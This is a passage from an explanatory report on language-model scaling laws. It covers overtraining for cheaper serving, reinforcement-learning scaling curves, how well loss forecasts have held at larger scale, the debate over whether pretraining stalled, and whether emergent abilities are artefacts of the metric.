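Sardana and colleagues put the saving at 17%, close to the table's result for the published constants. The refitted constants raise it to more than 25%, so the correction strengthens the case for the smaller model. The savings from serving the smaller model offset its extra training after about 640 billion tokens with the published constants and 330 billion with the refitted ones.

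The case is even stronger when measured in money instead of compute. Training uses about half of a processor's capacity, but Sardana and colleagues assumed that generating answers uses only about 1%, because a model produces them one token at a time. With the same 2 trillion served tokens, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the equally good model that needs the least, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

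Two trillion tokens is a small amount by current standards. According to figures from Google's chief executive in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), the company was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its models in May 2026. At that rate, it would process 2 trillion in less than half an hour. The monthly total had grown about 330-fold in two years, from 9.7 trillion in 2024. Such rapid growth makes the method harder to apply, because a developer has to choose N and D before training, using a demand forecast that could be wrong by a large factor.

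Meta's Llama models are the best-known examples of overtraining. Meta said it overtrained the first LLaMA partly because smaller models cost less to run. The table shows how far the ratio of training tokens to parameters has risen since GPT-3.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 2020 | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
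| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 1 trillion | about 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 2 trillion | about 290 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15 trillion | about 210 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

Qwen3 0.6B was trained at 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. The smallest model in a family usually has the highest ratio, because overtraining a very large model is expensive. Llama 3 70B was trained on the same data as Llama 3 8B, but its ratio was only about ten times the Chinchilla ratio.

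Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than DeepMind used for Gopher, a model 35 times its size. Under the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of Llama's training compute, but it would need more than four times as much compute to process each token in use. The smaller model uses less compute overall after serving about 11 trillion tokens. Meta publishes the Llama models for others to download, so much of the saving goes to whoever runs them.

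That calculation probably makes Llama 3 8B look better than it is, because it extends the formula far beyond the ratios used to fit it. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They found no point at which loss stopped falling, but it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter would predict. The estimated minimum loss also depended heavily on which runs were included, rising from 0.17 with those runs alone to 1.45 with all of them. A developer planning to overtrain heavily therefore needs to include some heavily overtrained small models when fitting the formula.

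Overtraining also uses up text sooner. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would exhaust public text in 2027 if they trained at five times Chinchilla's ratio, and in 2025 at 100 times. In their simple model of costs and revenue, ratios that high could be profitable, depending on how much demand rises with quality.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Since 2024, developers have put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning. In this stage, a pretrained model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage took 100,000 processor-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement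 learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

Khatri and colleagues tried to do for reinforcement learning what the earlier laws had done for pretraining. Their measure was the pass rate, the average share of attempts that solve a problem, on 1,000 mathematics problems that they kept out of training. Because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, they used an S-shaped curve in place of a power law:

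P(C) = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

P₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling the model approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.60, a C_mid of 5,000 processor-hours and a B of 1. Its pass rate reaches 0.40 after 5,000 hours, 0.47 after 10,000, 0.56 after 50,000 and 0.58 after 100,000.

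In their largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters and predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. They also fitted it to the first 16,000 processor-hours of a run on a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. In both cases the results followed the prediction closely.

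These forecasts extrapolated to two to three times the compute used in the fit, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 drew on models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. These forecasts also predicted the rest of a run already under way, with the same model and problems, so a developer would have to pay for a third to a half of a run before getting such a forecast. Predicting the effect of doubling the compute is not very hard when a curve has nearly flattened, as in the invented example.

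The method is more useful for choosing between training recipes. Some recipes that looked better at small scale had lower ceilings, so researchers could use the fitted curves to decide which one to drop before it had used its full budget. Small technical choices could also change the ceiling substantially. For example, calculating the last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to its own recipe and is poor evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve in general.

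The curve may also be less dependable outside mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves and tested them on later stages of training. The accuracy of their predictions depended on the mixture of training problems and on the field used to test the model.

Reasoning models also shifted compute toward answering questions, because they write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, its charts showed accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning and with more compute used on each answer. Developers can now get better answers from a model after training has ended, but they need the extra compute for every question.

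Longer answers increase the compute needed for serving. Sardana and colleagues assumed an average request of 70 tokens and an answer of 215, so their 2 trillion tokens covered about 7 billion requests. If the model wrote 30 times as much for each answer, the same requests would take 46 trillion tokens. Serving them with the 7-billion-parameter model would use 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, over ten times its training compute. Under the serving formula, the best model would then be even smaller. But the formula assumes that models with equal loss process the same number of tokens, and a smaller model might need more reasoning to reach the same answer.

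### What a planner has to decide first

The Chinchilla rule gave one model size and one number of training tokens for a given amount of compute. Planners now have to choose an objective before they can use a scaling law to set either number. For the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, the refitted formula predicts the lowest loss, about 1.97, for a model with 81 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. It predicts a loss of 2.02 for Meta's model. A developer that wants the strongest model should train the larger one, but a developer that expects to serve enough tokens may prefer the smaller one, which is a tenth of the size and takes less compute to run.

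A shortage of data can then rule out a plan. A developer with 500 billion good tokens could train the larger model with three passes through the text. The smaller model would need 30 passes, or 15 trillion tokens, but by the 2023 formula, 500 billion tokens are never worth more than 8 trillion fresh ones, however often they are repeated. Developers have to do this calculation separately for each kind of text, because code can be usefully repeated fewer times than books.

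The hardest choice is how to divide a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because the formulas for the two stages predict different things. The Chinchilla formula predicts loss. Khatri and colleagues' curve predicts a pass rate for a model that already exists, so it cannot show which stage should get the next million dollars. The stages also affect each other. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the mixture-of-experts model in Khatri and colleagues' study matched the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Spending more on a larger pretrained model can therefore reduce the cost of reinforcement learning.

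Reinforcement learning can reduce what a developer gains from using more compute when the model is run. Cheng and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then let them attempt each test problem up to 1,024 times. Most often, training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, training raised one model's single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved at least once from 34% to 51%. A developer that plans to generate many answers and keep the best one should measure success over many attempts before deciding how much reinforcement learning to use.

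## How well has loss been predicted at larger scale?

All of these plans assume that a curve fitted to small training runs will hold for a much larger one. The strongest test of that assumption is a forecast that a developer makes before seeing the result. Checking whether completed runs lie on a smooth curve gives weaker evidence, because researchers can pick the formula and the runs that make the curve look good.

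### Forecasts made before the result

The best-known forecast of loss at larger scale is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which extrapolated a power law with a floor from smaller models. OpenAI measured every loss on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the smaller models used "at most 10,000x less compute", an ambiguous phrase that probably means each used no more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report uses the same wording, with 1,000 in place of 10,000, for a forecast of coding ability, and its abstract says those models used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If the wording means the same for the loss forecast, OpenAI extrapolated across at least four orders of magnitude of compute.

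Outsiders can check very little of OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants, the size of the error, or GPT-4's parameter count, training compute and data. Its chart measures compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the final point lies on the fitted line but cannot use the line to predict a later model's loss. OpenAI also published the forecast only alongside the result, so nobody outside the company would know if it had made other forecasts that failed.

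Marin, an open-source project that trains language models, dealt with that last problem by publishing its forecast in advance. The team predicted a final loss of 2.252 for a run of 10²³ FLOP (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The model was a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Its final loss was lower than the forecast, which pleased the developers. This was still a forecasting error, and anyone relying on the forecast would have expected a weaker model. The run used about a third of GPT-3's compute, so it was far from the frontier.

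The most precise published figures come from particle physics rather than language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data, using 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The researchers then trained five larger models with up to 113 times that much compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. For each of the 136 combinations, the researchers had tried several learning rates and random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, so that badly tuned small models would not distort the curve. Few teams can run that many trials at large scale, and the largest of the five models used about a thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

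Forecasting is easier once the large run has started. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) found that a model's final loss can generally be estimated about a third of the way through training. Such an estimate can help a developer decide whether to abandon a disappointing run, but it comes too late to inform the decision to start it. The same study found that model families differ in how loss depends on size, but that one trained model from a new family, combined with a curve from another family, is sometimes enough for an accurate estimate.

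### Forecasts of runs that already existed

Testing predictions on completed runs takes less compute than training new ones, and leaving the largest runs out of the fit makes the test fairer. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) does this with the 245 Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, fitting two formulas to the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters and using them to predict the loss of the other 24. Excluding one larger run with a loss above 3.15, the average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a formula that allows a curve on log-log axes.

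Such small errors in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. At a loss of 2.2, an error of 1.34% is about 0.03 nats. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by that much would take roughly 50% more compute.

The same paper shows that leaving out the floor can make predictions much worse. The researchers fitted curves to the losses of five small models on the text of LAMBADA, then used the curves to predict the losses of three larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters. A power law with no floor was off by about 22% on average and underestimated the largest model's loss by 0.50 nats. Adding a floor cut the average error to 5.9% for models trained on the standard version of their dataset and 10.2% for models trained on a version without duplicates. An error of 10% is still too large for most planning.

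Large runs also tend to use larger batches, but the Chinchilla formula doesn't account for batch size. Li and Maddison, in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, propose a formula based on model size, batch size and the number of training steps. They report that it predicts loss better than the Chinchilla formula at up to 1,000 times the compute used in the fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is less encouraging about the field as a whole. It says the promise of predicting large runs from small ones "proved difficult to keep", citing mainly the conflicting laws that different teams have drawn from small models.

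### How much the fit depends on the researcher's choices

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Of these, 45 gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how the researchers fitted the curve, 19 included the analysis code, and 17 provided the measurements or the trained models. Only 13 covered models with more than 2 billion parameters. Most of the surveyed papers reported no meaningful validation of the law, and researchers did not agree on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely be extended.

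Li and colleagues then refitted laws to three collections of training runs, changing one choice at a time. For budgets above 10²² FLOP, the estimated best ratio was below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with ratios of at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with ratios of at least 22. An estimate of the best ratio may therefore partly reflect which ratios the researcher tried. Dropping the largest models, using one learning rate for every model, or starting the fitting software from different initial values also changed the results.

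In 2025, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues studied the same problem with a larger set of models in *Gemstones*. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each and saved more than 4,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. They then estimated how fast the best model size grows with compute, using two methods adapted from the Chinchilla study. The table gives the exponent for this growth for each selection of checkpoints.

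| Checkpoints used | Exponent from the lowest-loss runs | Exponent from a fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Trained with half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| After lowering the learning rate to zero | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With 1,000 times the compute, an exponent of 0.46 implies a model 24 times larger, and an exponent of 0.80 implies one 250 times larger. The 0.80 is an extreme case because the selection of models behind it included none close to the best split. After 120 billion tokens, even the largest had trained on 60 tokens per parameter, three times the Chinchilla ratio. But a more ordinary choice also changed the exponent, which rose from 0.51 to 0.61 when McLeish and colleagues refitted Chinchilla's own data using only five of its models.

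Loss forecasts are more robust than this advice on model size. Loss changes so little near the best size that two teams could disagree by a factor of two about how large a model to train and still predict nearly the same loss.

Loss forecasts become less certain the further they extrapolate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast's range in proportion to the logarithm of how far it extrapolates. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor is off by about 5% at 100 times the compute and 10% at 10,000 times. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this error.

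### The claim that pretraining had stalled

In late 2024 the press reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less than the company hoped, and headlines announced the end of scaling. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, one of the most prominent believers in scaling, told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl quoted him that December in their essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, but thought it was premature to declare scaling dead.

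OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier GPT model had roughly 100 times the scale of the one before, but Epoch estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

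These events are better evidence that developers had slowed the growth of pretraining compute than that the scaling laws had failed. A law relating loss to compute fails if a developer uses the compute and loss does not fall as predicted, and none of the reports included such a measurement. Continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. By You's estimate, this would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were cheaper ways to improve models.

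Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on scaling, accepts that the laws may well still hold. He thinks annual growth in frontier pretraining compute has fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each further tenfold increase now brings fewer practical benefits.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere before founding Adaption Labs, made a broader case in her essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) recounts that she collected examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the older Falcon 180B. These examples are good reasons not to judge a model by its size, but they do not contradict the scaling laws. Meta heavily overtrained Llama 3 8B and used newer data and methods, and a law fitted to one family of models makes no prediction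 about another.

Hooker went further in a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’*. "Scaling laws are broken now," she said, arguing that developers could no longer get gains by scaling up the Transformer. But when the interviewer mentioned that Dario Amodei still saw gains from pretraining, she replied that even if he was right, she did not expect anyone to quadruple their model's size in the next year. That is a prediction about what developers will spend, and it could be correct even if the scaling laws hold perfectly.

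### OpenAI's measurements

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models (its models after pretraining and before later stages). These losses can be used to test the stalling claim without relying on product reviews. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of company code.

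Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, then changed little through GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, and OpenAI's models reached about 0.76 in 2026. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI systems helped design its most recent models.

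The critics were therefore right that, by this measure, the pretraining behind most of OpenAI's products hardly improved between 2023 and 2025. Most of the progress users saw in that period must have come from later stages of training. GPT-4.5, the release that did most to spread the idea of a stall, was an exception. OpenAI's chart places it at about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so it was a clear improvement at predicting text. The later fall to 0.76 also contradicts the claim that pretraining had run out of gains. Raschka draws the same conclusion, but he would like to see the losses plotted against training compute.

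Without that plot, the series cannot test a scaling law, because it shows loss against time, and OpenAI changed its compute, methods and data together over these years. Not knowing the loss floor makes it even harder to infer compute from the losses. The table shows how much extra compute a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take if methods and data stayed the same and the loss above the floor fell with the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178. That exponent was fitted to DeepMind's losses on text and may not apply to OpenAI's losses on code, so the numbers are only illustrative.

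| Assumed floor | Increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7 times |
| 0.50 | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 41 times |
| 0.65 | about 120 times |

All of these floors are compatible with OpenAI's expectation that future models will reach 0.68 to 0.70. The same measurements could therefore reflect either a modest or an enormous increase in compute, even before allowing for better methods.

Ord has suggested that the series' long flat stretch and subsequent steep fall may be an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI doubled it for GPT-4o in 2024. As with Jurassic-1, a larger vocabulary divides the same text into fewer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as before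 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI did not adjust for this, the flat stretch may hide some real improvement. The later fall would be unaffected as long as the newer models share a tokenizer.

Loss on one kind of test data may also not reflect a model's general abilities. If OpenAI raised the share of code in its training data, its models would get better at predicting code without necessarily getting better at anything else. OpenAI warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what it trained them on. The results in *Gemstones* offer some reassurance, because its models ranked the same on four collections of web text. However, those models had all trained on the same data, so the results don't show what happens when the training mixture changes.

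Comparisons between companies are harder still. Microsoft's AI chief has said that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft avoided this problem for its MAI-2 Base model by using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819.

### Better methods and data move the curve

A scaling law holds for only one combination of architecture, training method and data. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the industry has used "scaling" for parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. It adds that clear laws exist only for how loss on text from one source depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data from that source.

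A better recipe gives a lower loss for the same compute. Researchers often express the improvement as effective compute, the amount of compute an older recipe would need for the same result. In the simplest case, the formula becomes:

L = L∞ + A × (k × C)^−α

The old recipe has a k of 1. A new recipe with a k of 10 does as well as the old one would with ten times the compute, so the whole curve moves left on a chart. This assumes that k is the same at every scale. If a new method also changes the exponent, its advantage grows or shrinks as the runs get larger.

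Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how far the curve moved between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a publicly documented method for building and training a model and a public text dataset, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The earliest pairing was GPT-2 with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit. The 2025 pairing was OLMo-2 with text from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by software trained to identify pages that improve a model.

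At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better models the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in the scores. Multiplying the two factors gives about 44, so a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP with the 2025 recipe would match one of roughly 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the 2019 recipe. This is equivalent to compute efficiency improving by almost 90% a year.

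These numbers describe benchmark scores rather than loss, because Patel and Han reasoned that losses on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data. They used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Their models were also tiny, and the runs used less than a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help large models less, because these have the capacity to learn from worse text too. They also think their comparison undervalues work on models, much of which has gone into making very large runs possible. For example, a method that stops training from breaking down on 100,000 processors would show no benefit in a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

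The result means that a scaling law gives forecasters only part of what they need. To predict the best loss three years from now, they must also estimate how much compute developers will use and how far k will rise, and the law predicts neither. OpenAI's flat stretch and sudden fall suggest that k does not have to rise at a steady rate.

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the laws have held through so many technical changes because they leave out implementation details. Lu interprets C as "logical compute", the work that a standard version of the model would require, and treats better chips, software and model designs as ways of doing that work with less energy. In Lu's formula, with an exponent of 0.063 and a constant supply of power, loss above the floor would fall by about 14% in ten years if efficiency never improved, and by about 25% if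 efficiency doubled every two years. This interpretation usefully explains why progress can continue along such a shallow curve, but no new experiments support it. It also makes the law harder to refute, because an analyst can count almost any surprising improvement as a gain in efficiency.

### What theories of power laws support

A good theory of why the loss curve has its shape could justify extrapolating it beyond the measured range. Some theories, including Zhao's toy model, trace the power law to patterns in the data, while Liu traces it to the design of language models. This account includes two sources of loss besides interference between features. First, successive layers mostly average out one another's errors, which adds a loss that shrinks in inverse proportion to depth. Second, the way a model turns its calculations into probabilities slows learning, so another part of the loss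 shrinks only in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time.

Together these parts imply that loss above the floor should fall as C^(−1/6), or about C^−0.167, close to the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178. Liu also fitted the theory to about 200 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, with an average error of 0.4%. That agreement is encouraging, but the runs were already public, and a good fit to one curve cannot show which explanation is right, because a theory based on patterns in data can also produce a power law.

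The difference matters for planning because Liu argues that developers with varied, high-quality text need additional training steps more than new text, while theories based on the data suggest that new text remains essential. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, further passes through the same text eventually stopped helping, so there is a limit to how far a developer can follow Liu's advice.

Liu concludes that loss will keep falling towards its floor without levelling off early. This follows only if the theory's assumptions still hold at larger scale, and the theory does not predict where the floor is. The exponent could also change. In Liu's most optimistic scenario, new architectures would make the loss above the floor fall as C^(−1/2), so halving it would take four times the compute instead of 64 times.

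## Does lower loss tell what a model can do?

A forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict its abilities, because loss is an average over every token in the test text and any one task involves very few of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is part of the answer to a sum, and that a model's typical probability for these tokens rises from 1% to 95%. The model has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.00005 nats. Kaplan and colleagues saw differences of about 0.02 nats between runs that differed only in random starting point, so nobody would notice the new skill in a loss curve.

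Ganguli and colleagues compared loss to a season's average temperature and particular abilities to the daily weather, which is much harder to predict.

### Abilities that appeared abruptly

GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the model with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the one with 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues found similar jumps on other tasks. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing would score 25%, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, but the full model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved the problem barely changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled.

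The researchers also described surprises that no test score would reveal. A language model accepts any text as input, so its developer may not learn of an ability until somebody happens to ask for it, and until then a forecaster has no scores to extrapolate. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything.

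Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The table gives some of their examples, with the scale at which each ability appeared. LaMDA was a family of Google models built for conversation.

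| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Word problems in mathematics, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
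| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds depend heavily on how developers train and use a model. Writing out intermediate steps began to help models add eight-digit numbers at about 1/3,500 of the compute that GPT-3 needed to add shorter numbers without writing out the steps. Wei and colleagues also counted 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not. They suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain the gap.

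The last row of the table shows the risk of assuming that a larger model will fail where a smaller one did. When GPT-3 did badly on the word-meaning test, OpenAI's researchers suspected that its design or training objective was to blame and proposed a different kind of network. PaLM later beat chance on the same test with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the changes they had proposed.

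### The choice of metric

The most influential reply to Wei and colleagues was that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) starts from a simple mathematical model of an all-or-nothing test. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. If a language model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰.

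| Probability of getting each token right | Loss on the answer (nats per token) | Wrong tokens per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When an answer has ten tokens and all must be correct, raising accuracy per token from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the score from 0.11 to 0.60. The earlier rise in accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 is larger but adds only about 0.03 to the score. The score for an answer of n tokens is e^(−n × loss), so as loss falls smoothly, the score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, and the rise is sharper for longer answers.

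A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual improvement over that range would look like a jump on a chart.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, relied on either an exact match with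 the right answer or a multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit.

The researchers also deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability by changing the scoring. Small networks trained to recognise handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when they received credit only for getting several characters right in a row.

### What a different metric leaves unexplained

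A sudden jump in a score doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. The jump still matters, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If a cyberattack succeeds only when every step works, a model could suddenly become able to carry one out even though the number of tokens it gets right rises smoothly.

The metric may not account for the whole jump in GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, from 8% to 80% between the two largest models. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right or wrong independently, its accuracy per digit rose from 43% to 93%. That increase is smaller than the jump in raw scores, but it is still large for a single step in model size.

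Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument when they measured loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. They found that loss improved even among small models whose scores were no better than chance, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise. To forecast that, a developer needs to choose the task in advance, measure the probability that small models assign to correct answers, and find a curve that holds for larger models.

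Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible. They could not rerun the tests on several of the models, including PaLM and Gopher, because those models were private. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Some later studies have also found breakthroughs that remain after a change of metric.

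### Attempts to forecast task scores

OpenAI made one of the few public forecasts of a frontier model's ability before the result was known. For GPT-4 it chose HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company registered its predictions before training ended. It fitted this formula:

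average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

The pass rate is again the share of successful attempts, and α and k are positive constants. Taking the logarithm undoes much of the distortion in the ten-token example, because −log(p¹⁰) is ten times the loss per token. OpenAI therefore forecast a quantity that behaves much like loss, which helps explain why a power law worked.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where it called the prediction "very accurate", and wrote that its predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report doesn't give the size of the prediction errors, so outsiders can't tell how close a "very accurate" prediction was.

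The forecast is also limited because it predicts an average of logarithms, which differs from an average score. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 1%, its average pass rate is about 45%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 9.5%. More importantly, the method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least occasionally. It can forecast that a weak ability will become strong, but it excludes abilities that small models never show, which are the ones most likely to surprise a developer.

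The GPT-4 Technical Report states that some abilities "remain hard to predict". One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet without being misled by its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

*PassUntil* methods try to extend such forecasts to very low success rates by generating answers until one passes. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used small models to forecast results on HumanEval. The forecasts were less accurate for one series of models than for another, although fitting each problem individually helped. For problems too hard to measure this way, the paper used the loss on the correct answer. The slope of the relation between loss and success was about 0.22 in both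 series on HumanEval, but 0.43 and 0.96 on two other tasks. A developer would therefore have to measure how much a fall in loss improves success separately for each task.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Their scores on many tests fitted a pattern in which a few underlying capabilities explained most of the results, and model families differed only in how efficiently they turned compute into those capabilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that Ruan could predict from smaller models. Ruan also reports using scores on simpler tests to predict precisely how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

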